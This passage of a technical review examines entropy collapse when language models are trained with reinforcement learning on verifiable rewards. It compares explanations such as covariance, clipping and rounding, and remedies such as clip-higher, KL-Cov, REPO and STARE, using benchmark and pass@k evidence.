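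Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) give a different explanation in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*. They blame researchers' method of estimating the covariance, which treats entropy as uniform across the batch although it varies widely between positions. For example, if a token in a correct response has a probability of 99.99%, an update can hardly change the entropy at that position because there is almost none to lose. But if the batch average log-probability is −0.25, the token is well above average and gets a sizeable score. Since most tokens in a response are nearly certain, these misleading scores can outweigh the informative ones.

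Their own formula uses the entropy at each position, the token's probability and advantage, and whether clipping applies. Across three models, its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.61 to 0.72 with the measured entropy changes, compared with 0.04 to 0.08 for the batch-wide covariance. The linear correlation was lower, at about 0.4, so the formula ranks changes better than it predicts their size.

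This result weakens the AdamW explanation. Hao and colleagues also assume separate logits and a simple gradient step, but they tested their formula during standard GRPO training, which normally uses AdamW. If AdamW had broken the link between advantages and logit changes, their formula should have failed too.

Xu and colleagues, who did use AdamW, summed a similar estimate over all the tokens at each step. The total was strongly negative for the first 50 steps, while entropy fell sharply, and then approached zero as entropy levelled off. Like the curves of Cui and colleagues, this matches only the broad shape of a run, but the formula predicts the right sign and timing under AdamW, the optimizer that Jin and colleagues suspect.

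For small changes in logits, entropy changes by approximately minus the covariance between log-probability and the actual change in logits. This follows from the softmax function, so it holds for any optimizer and whether or not the network shares parameters. The derivation also assumes that logits change in proportion to advantage, which is only a rough approximation for a large network trained with AdamW. Computing the covariance over a whole batch adds a further approximation, and the result is a poor guide to what happens at individual tokens or steps.

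Even a perfect formula for the entropy at each position would not fully predict the logged entropy, which is an average over contexts, because training also changes which contexts are included. If a model starts writing longer checks of its own work, its average entropy can change even if its entropy in each old context stays the same.

### Whether positive advantages drive the collapse

Jin and colleagues propose a simpler account, in which tokens with positive advantages are the main cause of collapse. The model samples common tokens most often, so updates from successful responses mostly make those tokens more likely. Updates from failed responses take probability from common tokens and spread it over the alternatives.

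They tested this by training on only part of the data. When they used only tokens with advantages of zero or more, entropy ended at 0.015, slightly below the 0.018 of ordinary GRPO with the same number of updates. When they used only tokens with advantages of zero or less, entropy rose from about 0.37 nats to 0.88. Hao and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained separately on successes and failures.

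The sampling argument doesn't explain the large contrast between the runs. In the 80/20 example, if every sampled token gets the same positive advantage, sampling the common token lowers entropy, and sampling the rare one raises it by four times as much. The model samples the common token four times as often, so the two effects cancel. Wang and colleagues prove that the same cancellation holds on average for any distribution, to first order, as long as the samples come from the current model.

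Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) prove the same identity in *STARE*. They conclude that any net change in entropy must come from a statistical link between advantages and token probabilities, which is the covariance explanation. They also attribute collapse to how often the model samples common tokens, but by their identity, this frequency can't cause a net fall in entropy without such a link. *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise splits the entropy effect into the advantage and a second factor that depends only on the token and its distribution.

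The first-order theory also predicts that training on successes and training on failures move entropy in the same direction. In the 80/20 example, with a reward for the common token and the plain gradient, learning only from successes would widen the gap between the two logits by an average of 0.006 per update, and learning only from failures would widen it by 0.026. Both changes lower entropy, and learning from failures lowers it more.

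The same holds for any single prompt if the samples are fresh and nothing is clipped. Giving every response an equal push has no effect on average, so pushing successes up is equivalent to pushing failures down, apart from the size of the step. The difference between the two runs must therefore come from something outside this simple theory.

Clipping may explain why entropy is lower when training only on successes than when training only on failures. Jin and colleagues made four updates per batch in these runs, which is enough for clipping to take effect. Training only on successes can reach only the upper clipping limit, where Xu and colleagues found that blocked updates tend to be ones that would raise entropy, while training only on failures can reach only the lower limit, where they tend to be ones that would reduce it. This would produce the difference that both teams saw, but it is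 an inference from their separate results. AdamW could also contribute, since it rescales the two sets of gradients differently.

A result from another model fits the prediction that learning from failures can sharpen a model instead of spreading probability out. When Jin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct only on tokens with advantages of zero or less, the average probability of both correct and incorrect responses rose, although they had expected it to fall.

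Another comparison favours the covariance account. Randomly ignoring a small share of positive-advantage tokens raised the final entropy from 0.018 to 0.058 nats, but ignoring the same share of high-covariance tokens raised it to 0.209. Covariance therefore helps identify the tokens that matter most for entropy, even though it predicts individual steps badly. Changing the weight on positive advantages is a practical way to control entropy, but the evidence doesn't show that positive-advantage tokens cause collapse in an ordinary run.

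### How the collapse sustains itself

Luo and colleagues describe entropy collapse as a feedback loop. As probability concentrates on common tokens, the model samples rare ones less often. Successful responses then contain fewer of the tokens whose reinforcement would raise entropy, which makes the fall harder to reverse.

The 99% case in the two-token example shows that the pull towards lower entropy also weakens as entropy falls. Runs therefore tend to settle near zero entropy, with little pressure to move up or down. Eight rollouts have an 83% chance of including the rare token at least once in the 80/20 case, but only an 8% chance in the 99/1 case.

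The loop can also raise entropy. Luo and colleagues show that under certain statistical assumptions, with long responses and large batches, a small increase in the weight on rare tokens in successful responses is enough to turn a net fall in entropy into a net rise. The model then samples more rare tokens, which makes further rises easier. This result fits the scores of Cui and colleagues, which so nearly cancel that 0.2% of tokens was enough to determine the sign. A pretrained model's confidence in its usual answers pushes training towards collapse, but when the opposing effects are this closely balanced, modest changes to the training method can determine whether entropy falls or rises.

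## The view that collapse comes from training choices and can be prevented

In some experiments, changing one training setting made entropy rise instead of collapse. Jin and colleagues started with a model whose entropy was about 0.37 nats per token. Training with the standard clipping limits reduced it to 0.018. When they raised the upper limit from 0.2 to 0.28 and changed nothing else, entropy ended at 0.539. Results like this support the view that collapse is largely a side effect of common settings and that engineers can prevent it by choosing better ones.

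### The upper clipping limit

Standard clipping uses the same limit, 0.2, in both directions, but it restrains rare tokens far more than common ones. Raising a logit by 0.2 takes a 1% token to 1.22%, just past the limit of 1.2 times its old probability. The same change takes a 90% token to 91.7%, only 1.02 times its old value. A token that starts above 83% can't reach the upper limit, because 1.2 times its probability would be more than 1. Hao and colleagues counted clipping events in the first ten steps of a GRPO run and found that most involved low-probability tokens.

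In successful responses, the upper limit therefore restricts the rare tokens whose reinforcement would raise entropy, while the probability of common tokens can rise freely. DAPO, an open-source training system released in 2025, raises the upper limit to 0.28 and keeps the lower one at 0.2, a change researchers call clip-higher. A token with a probability of 1% can then rise to 1.28% in one batch, instead of 1.2%.

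The difference compounds over many batches. If a token starts with a probability of one in a million and rises by the maximum allowed in every batch, it needs about 76 batches to approach certainty under the old limit and about 56 under the new one. These figures are rough, because one large update can carry a token's probability past the limit before clipping takes effect, and updates to other tokens can change it through shared parameters. The token also has to appear in the rollouts, and a token that rare usually won't.

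Jin and colleagues tried several combinations of limits, always with four updates per batch:

| Lower limit | Upper limit | Final entropy (nats) | Average of five mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 (standard) | 0.018 | 45.0% |
| 0.2 | 0.28 (clip-higher) | 0.539 | 44.0% |
| 0.28 | 0.2 | 0.016 | 43.9% |
| 0.12 | 0.2 | 0.047 | 42.2% |
| None | None | 0.067 | 45.0% |

Loosening the lower clipping limit lets training reduce the probabilities of rare tokens in failed responses further, and entropy ended slightly lower. Tightening it had the opposite effect. Removing clipping altogether left entropy nearly four times as high as the standard limits did. Symmetric clipping therefore seems to make collapse worse, but clipping can't be the only cause, because entropy still fell by more than four-fifths without it.

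Petrenko and colleagues prove that if every token's probability stays within the clipping limits, the entropy in a given context can fall by at most 20% per batch and rise by at most 20%, or 28% with DAPO's limit. Clipping doesn't guarantee that condition, because it only stops sampled tokens from contributing further to the update. Even if the condition holds, entropy falling by 20% per batch could drop from 0.37 to 0.018 nats in 14 batches.

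### Repeated updates and narrow data

The number of updates per batch also affects entropy. Under the standard limits, Jin and colleagues found that entropy ended at 0.118 nats with one update per batch, 0.023 with two and 0.018 with four. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters followed the same pattern, ending at 0.136, 0.050 and 0.038. With the raised upper limit, however, extra updates made entropy rise faster, so repeated updates seem to amplify changes in entropy in whichever direction it is already moving.

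Some of this amplification may come from more training rather than from off-policy data. With other settings fixed, four updates per batch means four times as many updates over the whole run. That would explain why Xu and colleagues saw nearly the same collapse with one update per batch as with eight, once they raised the learning rate for the single update.

The extra updates raised rewards on the training problems, but the Qwen model's average test accuracy rose only from 44.1% with one update to 45.0% with four. The Llama model's average fell from 26.0% to 21.4%.

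Narrow training data also lowers entropy. Jin and colleagues grouped their 17,000 problems into 1,000 clusters of similar problems, then built small training sets from the largest clusters and compared them with random sets of the same size. With one update per batch, final entropy was 0.087 nats for 2,538 clustered problems and 0.104 for 2,538 random ones. The size of the training set made a bigger difference. With 616 problems, entropy ended at 0.024 for the clustered set and 0.029 for the random one, compared with 0.118 for the full set.

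Entropy can also be a poor guide to accuracy. The models trained on those two sets of 616 problems ended with almost equal entropy, but the one trained on the clustered set averaged 45.1% accuracy and the one trained on the random set 41.2%.

### Rounding errors

Training software can also cause collapse in ways that nobody chose. The software calculates the probability ratio used in clipping from the logarithms of the new and old probabilities. Petrenko and colleagues found that common software rounds these logarithms to bfloat16, a 16-bit format, by default. When they wrote, no single setting in the library they used turned this rounding off.

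Near the log-probability of a 1% token (−4.605), the format can only represent values about 0.03 apart. Rounding can therefore raise a true ratio of 1.17 above 1.2, and clipping then stops an increase that it should have allowed. In a DAPO run, rounding made tokens hit the upper limit more often and the lower limit less often. This resembled clipping with a tighter upper limit than lower limit, whereas DAPO intends the upper limit to be looser.

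Rounding changed the clipping outcome for fewer than 0.1% of tokens, but it seems to have had a large effect on entropy. Entropy originally collapsed under DAPO with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on AppWorld, the benchmark of multi-step tool use. After the researchers kept the log-probabilities at full precision and trained in float16, a 16-bit format with finer steps, entropy rose rapidly under the same algorithm. They conclude that some reported collapses may have been artefacts of numerical precision.

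Their explanation of why rounding favours one side is less convincing than the measurement. They prove that rounding makes ratios too high on average, but by their formula the excess for a token with 1% probability is only about 0.008%. This rounding also can't explain collapse in runs with one update per batch, where there is nothing to clip, and they found no measurable effect from it there.

### Adding entropy to the objective

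The traditional remedy is an entropy bonus, which adds the policy entropy, multiplied by a coefficient, to the quantity that training maximises. The coefficient is hard to set, and a value that works in one set-up can be too weak in another. In the experiments of Cui and colleagues, 0.001 had little effect, 0.005 kept entropy stable and 0.01 made it explode. In those of Jin and colleagues, 0.001 was enough to lessen the collapse, and 0.002 made entropy climb continuously late in training.

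An entropy bonus rewards a model for spreading probability across more tokens, whether they are promising alternatives or nonsense. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, entropy reaches its maximum of 11.5 nats when every token is equally likely. The bonus alone would push a model towards that point, and only the reward for correct answers counteracts it.

Jin and colleagues used an adaptive bonus from the technical report on a model called Skywork Open Reasoner 1 to hold entropy near its starting value. The bonus's coefficient grows while entropy is below a chosen threshold and shrinks while entropy is above it, so a developer has to choose the threshold but doesn't have to guess the coefficient. The average score was 43.1% with a threshold of 0.2 nats and 45.4% with a threshold at the model's original entropy.

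Petrenko and colleagues' ADAPO applies the same idea to clipping. It starts from DAPO's limits and, after each batch, compares entropy with its initial value. It raises the upper limit by 5% if entropy is too low, up to a maximum of 0.32, and lowers it by 5% if entropy is too high, down to a minimum of 0.2.

### Changing the weight of particular tokens

Other remedies change how strongly individual tokens count in an update. The two methods of Cui and colleagues restrain the few tokens with the highest covariance scores:

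- Clip-Cov removes a random selection of high-scoring tokens from the update. The selection amounts to 0.02% of all tokens in the batch.
- KL-Cov keeps the highest-scoring tokens in the update but penalises changes to their probabilities. It covered the top 0.2% of tokens for a 7-billion-parameter model and the top 0.02% for a 32-billion-parameter one.

Very high scores mostly come from penalties on rare tokens in failed responses, so both methods probably work mainly by softening those penalties. Each method also has a setting that raises or lowers entropy. KL-Cov gave the steadier curves.

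In positive-advantage reweighting, Jin and colleagues multiply the contribution of every token in a successful response by a weight between 0 and 1. In the version with feedback, the weight starts at 0, so the model at first learns only from failures. At each step, the weight rises by 0.05 if entropy is at or above 0.2 nats and falls by 0.05 if it is below. This held entropy close to 0.2 nats. Two simpler versions, which raise the weight on a fixed schedule, ended with entropy at 0.33 and 0.05 nats.

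REPO, from Petrenko and colleagues, adjusts each token's advantage according to the token's probability. Its practical version multiplies the advantage of a token with probability p by 1 − ζ ln p in a successful response and by 1 + ζ ln p in a failed one. With ζ at 0.05, the highest value they allowed, the size of the advantage for a token with 1% probability grows by 23% in a successful response and shrinks by 23% in a failed one. For a token with 90% probability, it changes by about half a percent. The software doubles ζ when entropy is below its starting value and halves it when entropy is above. If entropy stays too high, ζ becomes negative and the effect reverses.

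Another version of REPO is mathematically equivalent to an entropy bonus but uses less memory. It needs only the probability of each token the model sampled, whereas computing the bonus exactly requires the probabilities of the whole vocabulary at every position.

Hao and colleagues showed that one popular kind of reweighting can speed up an entropy collapse that is already under way. Several methods give larger advantages to tokens at high-entropy positions, on the theory that the model explores there. But entropy also changes most at those positions, in either direction, so the extra weight amplifies the change. Policies trained with two such methods lost entropy faster than those trained with plain GRPO. Their own method, STEER, estimates how much each token would change entropy and reduces the weight of those with the largest effects, which slows both rises and falls. In their main experiments,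 no token lost more than 30% of its weight.

Two methods from mid-2026 balance the opposing effects more directly. OPEFO, which Xu and colleagues published in May, groups the tokens in a batch by whether they are expected to raise or lower entropy and adds up the estimated effects in each group. It then rescales the two groups so that their effects cancel. If the tokens that lower entropy have three times the total effect of those that raise it, OPEFO multiplies the first group's contributions by 0.5 and the second group's by 1.5. It has no target level, so it can hold entropy steady but isn't designed to restore entropy already lost.

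STARE, which Luo and colleagues published in June, sets a target for entropy. While entropy is below the target, STARE gives extra weight to the most improbable tokens in successful responses, and one version also reduces the weight of the most improbable tokens in failed responses. Otherwise, training reverts to GRPO. The researchers report that STARE kept entropy within the target band for more than 5,000 steps with 7-billion-parameter models, and for more than 1,500 steps with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters.

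### How much the remedies help

Most of these methods do control entropy. How much they improve accuracy depends heavily on who tests them. Three teams compared several of the same remedies, with these average scores on mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | Cui and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Cui and colleagues, Qwen2.5-32B | Jin and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Hao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
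| GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% | 45.0% | 44.2% |
| Clip-higher | 38.8% | 47.2% | 44.0% | 44.7% |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% | 45.0% | 45.7% |
| KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% | 43.5% | 44.4% |

Scores are comparable only within a column, because the teams used different sets of benchmarks. KL-Cov gained 2.0 and 6.4 points in its inventors' tests, but in the other two teams' tests it gained 0.2 points and lost 1.5. Clip-Cov did somewhat better, but it scored 1.7 points below GRPO when Hao and colleagues also tested it on a 14-billion-parameter model.

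The starting model may explain part of this. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was already specialised in mathematics and may have had less left to discover. Cui and colleagues suggest that the 32-billion-parameter model gained most because its pretraining had given it more potential to explore. Its 6.4-point gain is large, but about two-thirds of it came from two AIME sets with only 60 problems in total, and its score on each set rose by about 15 points. Neither of the other teams tested a model of that size.

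New methods tend to outperform others in the papers that introduce them, so the latest results warrant caution. KL-Cov, for example, looked similarly strong before other teams tried it. In tests by Hao and colleagues, STEER scored 48.6%, 4.4 points above GRPO and well ahead of every other remedy. It also beat GRPO by 0.5 to 2.5 points on coding tasks. Xu and colleagues report that OPEFO performed best across six mathematics benchmarks and two starting models. Luo and colleagues report that STARE beat DAPO and other methods by 4% to 8% in average accuracy on AIME 2024 and 2025.

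Jin and colleagues, who tested the widest range of remedies, found much smaller differences. Positive-advantage reweighting with feedback had the best average of all their runs, but it beat plain GRPO by only 0.7 points. On the Llama model, it scored 21.6% against 21.4% for plain GRPO. Plain GRPO with one update per batch scored 26.0% on the same model, so the number of updates per batch mattered far more there than the remedy did.

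The case for the remedies is stronger on AppWorld. After fixing the rounding problems, Petrenko and colleagues ran each method three times and compared entropy at the best checkpoint with its initial value. RLOO in this table is a simpler algorithm that makes one update per batch, so it needs no clipping.

| Method | AppWorld, 8 billion parameters | Entropy change | AppWorld, 32 billion parameters | Entropy change | AIME 2024, 32 billion parameters | Entropy change |
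|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 46% | −64% | 67% | −57% | 51% | +40% |
| GRPO with adaptive bonus | 48% | −6% | 71% | +27% | not tested | not tested |
| REPO | 49% | −9% | 73% | +7% | 49% | +117% |
| DAPO | 51% | +40% | 73% | +298% | 43% | +519% |
| ADAPO | 53% | −2% | 78% | +102% | 46% | +198% |
| RLOO | 53% | +4% | 77% | −36% | 53% | +28% |

Every alternative beat GRPO on AppWorld, by 2 to 11 points. On AIME with the larger model, GRPO beat all the alternatives except RLOO, and entropy under GRPO had risen without any intervention. This fits earlier comparisons, in which keeping entropy high helped most on tasks that were new to the model.

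On AppWorld, ADAPO and RLOO did about equally well with the larger model, although entropy doubled under one and fell by about a third under the other, so the results don't identify an ideal level of entropy. RLOO differs from GRPO in more than its effect on entropy, so its good results can't be credited to entropy alone. It may be a better way to train when it is practical to collect new rollouts for every update.

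### Entropy explosion

A method that raises entropy can raise it so much that successful responses become rarer and rewards provide little training signal. An entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.01 had this effect in Cui and colleagues' experiments. Clip-higher improved performance at first but then became unstable, and performance levelled off and declined.

Clip-higher has no mechanism to stop raising entropy once it has recovered. Rare tokens still have extra room to rise in probability, and as they become more common, the model samples them more often and can reinforce them more. For example, in the 32-billion-parameter DAPO runs in the table, entropy reached about four times its initial value on AppWorld and about six times on AIME.

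High entropy did more damage on AIME than on AppWorld. DAPO scored 6 points above GRPO on AppWorld but 8 points below it on AIME, where it had the worst result of any method. ADAPO, which can tighten the upper limit again, had smaller entropy increases and better scores than DAPO on both. But its entropy still doubled on AppWorld and nearly tripled on AIME. Once its upper limit is back at 0.2, ADAPO has no other way to lower entropy.

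Learning only from failures can also make entropy explode. When Jin and colleagues trained the Llama model this way, entropy fluctuated widely and ended at 2.18 nats, equivalent to about nine equally likely options for every token. The model's average score rose from 14.6% to 17.1%, whereas plain GRPO raised it to 21.4% even though entropy collapsed.

Because entropy can explode, a developer can't simply choose the strongest remedy. Methods with feedback reduce this risk, but the developer still has to pick a target entropy, and no one has shown how to find the right one in advance. Petrenko and colleagues used the entropy at the start of training, which is convenient but not necessarily the best value. Jin and colleagues chose 0.2 nats for their reweighting method, about half their model's starting entropy.

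### Fresh samples and the starting model

If collapse came mainly from clipping and off-policy updates, a run with one update per batch should avoid it. Results from such runs are mixed. Entropy fell by about two-thirds, from 0.37 to 0.118 nats, in Jin and colleagues' single-update run, and almost to zero in Xu and colleagues' run. With RLOO, entropy fell by 36% for the larger model on AppWorld and by 29% for the smaller model on AIME, but rose slightly for the other two pairings of model and benchmark.

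Clip-higher has no effect in such runs. Every update uses responses from the current model, so the ratio of new to old probability is always 1 and never reaches the clipping limit. To control entropy there, a developer needs a method that changes the objective or the weights, such as an entropy bonus, REPO or OPEFO. Xu and colleagues designed OPEFO for this case.

Petrenko and colleagues conclude that the starting model also plays a major role in entropy collapse, whatever the algorithm. In most of their experiments, GRPO and a close variant called LOOP lost entropy faster than RLOO. With an older model, Qwen2.5-32B, RLOO's entropy collapsed quickly while LOOP's did not. Before training, that model solved close to 40% of the easier AppWorld tasks, compared with under 10% for the Qwen3 models.

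This result weakens the view that collapse comes only from bad settings. A model that is already confident in mostly correct answers will tend to lose entropy under any method that rewards correct answers. Developers can choose settings that speed up, slow or reverse that loss. But to prevent collapse in such a model, they have to counteract the effect of the reward for as long as training continues.

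### Entropy control in large training runs

Entropy control is now used beyond small experiments, but it is much less clear how common it is in the largest training runs. In May 2025, Cui and colleagues wrote that most recent work left out both entropy bonuses and KL penalties because these were too sensitive to their coefficients or harmed performance. Since then, DAPO's raised clipping limit has become a standard baseline for new methods.

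Some model developers do use feedback control. The adaptive bonus came from the Skywork report. Jin and colleagues also describe AEPO, which the QwenLong-L1.5 team introduced in 2025 to stabilise training of its model for reasoning over long documents. AEPO sometimes removes failed responses from the update, depending on the current entropy. Learning only from successes lowered entropy in Jin and colleagues' experiments, so AEPO probably limits increases in entropy. If so, at least one team working on a sizeable model was worried about entropy explosion as well as collapse.

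Apple employees developed REPO and ADAPO, and Tencent employees worked on both STEER and STARE. This research doesn't show that either company uses these methods to train its main products. The experiments used models of at most 32 billion parameters, and the same settings may not work at larger scales.

### Whether remedies preserve strategies or only wording

A remedy could keep policy entropy high by preserving either several ways of solving a problem or several ways of phrasing the same solution. The usual measures of diversity don't distinguish between the two. Jin and colleagues found a rank correlation of about 0.88 between entropy and n-gram diversity, which measures how rarely responses repeat the same short sequences of tokens. But n-gram diversity would be higher for one proof worded in two ways than for two different proofs in similar language.

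The design of these remedies gives little reason to expect them to preserve variety in strategy more than variety in wording. REPO and STARE adjust GRPO's uniform advantage according to how improbable each token was, so an unusual synonym in a correct answer gets as much extra credit as an equally unusual step that changes the method of solution. If there are more choices of wording than of method, most of the entropy that these remedies preserve may be in the wording.

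Pass@64 is a better test because extra phrasing alone doesn't solve more problems. Jin and colleagues report it for mathematics, which the model trained on, and for two other tasks, coding and following instructions:

| Training run | Final entropy (nats) | Pass@64, mathematics | Pass@64, coding and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | about 0.37 | 68.4% | 55.3% |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 71.3% | 52.5% |
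| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 74.4% | 53.2% |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 74.4% | 51.6% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 75.8% | 51.8% |
| Clip-higher | 0.539 | 73.8% | 49.3% |
| Learning only from failures | 0.884 | 73.5% | 44.3% |

In mathematics, the remedies raised pass@64 by about 2 to 5 points over plain GRPO with four updates per batch, which suggests they preserved some useful variety. But making one update per batch helped about as much as most of them, and pass@64 did not keep rising with entropy. On the other two tasks, the runs with the highest entropy solved the fewest problems, so whatever variety they kept was of little use.

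Hao and colleagues tested up to 1,024 attempts per problem on AIME, where STEER did better than the other methods. With that many attempts, a model has a 64% chance of finding a solution that it produces only once in a thousand tries, so the result suggests that STEER preserves rare correct solutions. However, every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model that guesses more varied numbers will get more problems right by luck. These guesses count as successes because only the final answer is checked.

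In their more direct comparison, which included KL-Cov, Yu and colleagues found a narrower range of correct strategies after training. A remedy may slow that narrowing, but their single runs are not enough to estimate by how much.

The best evidence that remedies preserve more than varied wording comes from Petrenko and colleagues' two-task experiment, in which the models that learned the second task well had trained with DAPO or REPO. Varied wording alone would probably not help a model learn to use unfamiliar software tools. The researchers did not examine which behaviours survived the first round of training, so the models may have kept several complete strategies, or only enough randomness at the right points to find new ones.

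## How lower entropy changes which strategies get sampled

After entropy collapses, a model mostly stops sampling the less usual strategies that were still fairly common beforehand. Entropy is a much poorer guide to whether the model will sample strategies that were already very rare, as the arithmetic of a single choice shows.

### One branching point

Suppose a model reaches a point where tokens A and B each have a probability of almost 0.5 and lead to different methods of solving the problem. Token C has a probability of one in a million and leads to a method the model almost never uses. The rewards favour A, and training continues until A has a probability of 0.99 and B has 0.01.

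The plain policy gradient scales each logit's change by the token's probability, so C's logit hardly moves, whether or not C would have earned a reward. The logits of A and B each have to move by about 2.3, in opposite directions, to reach odds of 99 to 1. C still loses some probability because softmax divides exp(z) for every token by the same total, which rises from 2 to about 10 if A and B both start with a logit of zero.

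| Token | Probability before | Probability after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.99 | about twice as likely |
| B | 0.5 | 0.01 | 50 times rarer |
| C | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 5 million | 5 times rarer |

The gap between B and C widens as the collapse continues. When B is 5,000 times rarer than at the start, C is only 50 times rarer.

Most strategies depend on several choices, so the effect compounds. The probability of a strategy that needs B at three such points falls from one in eight to one in a million. In batches of 4,096 rollouts, it would go from appearing about 512 times per batch to appearing about once every 240 batches.

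The probability of a strategy that needs C at one point and A at the other two falls only from one in 4 million to about one in 5.1 million, because A's gains at two points almost make up for C's loss at the third. Collapse most reduces the probability of strategies that had been close alternatives to the dominant one. An exploit that follows the model's usual path except for one improbable step would become only slightly less likely.

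The factor of five for C depends on using the plain gradient and separate logits. Under the natural gradient, C's logit would move with its own advantage, so an unrewarded C would fall as fast as B. In a real network, C's logit also moves when updates to other tokens change parameters they share with C. The example therefore gives only a baseline for how concentration affects a rare token, and real training could leave C well above or below it.

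### What the average hides

In the example, entropy at the branching point falls from 0.693 to 0.056 nats, almost all of it from A and B. C contributes 0.000014 nats before training and 0.000003 afterwards. Logged entropy is averaged over every position, so in a 5,000-token response with one branching point like this, C initially adds about three billionths of a nat to the logged figure.

Rare tokens can collectively have a visible effect on entropy. Ten thousand tokens with a probability of one in a million each would add about 0.14 nats, which is easy to see on a training curve. But the curve wouldn't show which of those tokens had kept their probability, and a rare strategy may depend on just one of them. A fall in policy entropy is therefore good evidence that options with probabilities of a few percent or more have become less likely, but almost no evidence about whether a particular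 one-in-a-million option has.

### Groups with no training signal

Even when a model does sample an unusual strategy, the update may ignore it, because GRPO learns nothing from a group whose rollouts all get the same reward. With a success rate of s and N independent rollouts, the chance of such a group is

s^N + (1 − s)^N.

| Success rate on the prompt | Groups of 8 with no signal | Groups of 512 with no signal |
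|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 60% |
| 1% | 92% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 0.8% | almost none |
| 95% | 66% | almost none |
| 99% | 92% | 0.6% |

The formula gives the same result at success rates of 1% and 99%, but at 99% the model has little accuracy left to gain on that prompt. Reward also stops changing its mix of methods there, because a rare method that succeeds alongside seven ordinary successes gets no reinforcement. At 1%, the model still has nearly everything to learn, but most of its groups contain only failures.

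Training moves prompts towards both ends of this table. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, counted how often a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model solved each problem in the Minerva mathematics benchmark. After training, more problems had a success rate near 100% and fewer had a rate of 10% or 20%. There were also more problems that the model never solved.

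Developers can recover some of the lost signal by changing what goes into a group. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that looks for problems slightly too hard for the model and adds a small amount of guidance from a teacher model. Some rollouts then succeed, and ordinary reinforcement learning can take over. Over several rounds, more of the problems produced groups with a useful signal, and the model learned to solve problems it had previously failed even with many attempts. This suggests that the model had failed on those problems because it lacked rewarded examples, not because it was unable to learn them.

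### Evidence from text diversity and repeated attempts

Entropy is a good guide to how varied a model's text is, as the correlation of 0.88 that Jin and colleagues found with n-gram diversity shows. Pass@k is closer to a measure of strategies, and there the same team's results are much less tidy. In their plain GRPO run with four updates per batch, whose entropy collapsed, average pass@64 rose by about 3 points on mathematics and fell by about 3 on the other two benchmarks. Both averages hide large differences between benchmarks:

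| Benchmark | Untrained, pass@64 | After collapse, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 60.0% | 63.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 33.3% | 56.7% |
| MATH500 | 95.6% | 90.8% |
| AMC 2023 | 92.5% | 90.0% |
| Minerva | 60.3% | 55.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 30.2% | 34.6% |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 80.5% | 70.4% |

The rise in the mathematics average depends on AIME 2025, where the model solved 17 of 30 problems instead of 10. Without that benchmark, the average falls from 77.1% to 74.9%. Jin and colleagues also used AIME 2025 to choose which checkpoint to test, so its score is the one most likely to be too high. Outside mathematics, the decline comes entirely from instruction following, while coding improved. The run therefore doesn't show that collapse preserves a model's reach, or that it reduces reach on every kind of task.

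Their correlations between entropy and pass@64 also fit this pattern. They ranged from 0.46 to 0.59 on MATH500, AMC 2023 and Minerva, so models with higher entropy tended to solve more of those problems over 64 attempts. The correlations were weak on the two AIME sets, at 0.13 and 0.25, and slightly negative on coding and instruction tasks.

Yue and colleagues made the best-known case that training narrows what a model can find. They compared trained models with their starting models across several model families and tasks in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, the starting 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In a separate run tracked throughout training, pass@1 on the training problems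 rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily declined.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Coding showed the same pattern, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance. The researchers also read the responses to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The untrained model produced at least one valid derivation for 24 of the 25 problems it solved, and the trained model did so for 23 of 25.

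The branching example shows one possible mechanism. If method A works better than B on most problems, and updates for one problem also affect others, training will favour A even on the few problems that only B can solve. The model becomes more reliable overall but stops solving those few problems.

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR*, found the same crossover with Qwen2.5-7B and eight rollouts per prompt. These are averages over six mathematics benchmarks:

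| Attempts per problem | Untrained | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.8% | 38.3% |
| 8 | 51.0% | 53.9% |
| 16 | 57.3% | 58.1% |
| 32 | 63.0% | 61.8% |
| 128 | 72.2% | 67.8% |

Verma also reports a crossover with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, but its pass@64 drops from 66.7% to 63.3%, a difference of one problem out of 30.

The sampling settings in these tests probably make the loss look larger than it is. Yue and colleagues and Shen and colleagues both tested at a temperature of 0.6, which sharpens the distribution, and then sampled only from the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of it. At a branching point with two options, these settings exclude the less likely one once its original probability falls below about 15%. Both teams trained at a temperature of 1.0, where a model could still try an option with a 1% probability, so a strategy can disappear from a pass@k test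 long before it disappears from training. Jin and colleagues tested at 1.0 with no cut-off, which may be one reason their losses in mathematics were smaller.

Training often promotes correct answers that were already far from rare. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identified 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong when it always chose its most probable token, but got right after training. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, with an average success rate of 23.5% per attempt.

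### Whether lost entropy explains the lost solutions

Yue and colleagues concluded that lower entropy contributes to these losses but doesn't fully account for them. They raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its outputs had as much entropy as those of the untrained model. The trained model then did slightly better over many attempts, but still did worse than the untrained model.

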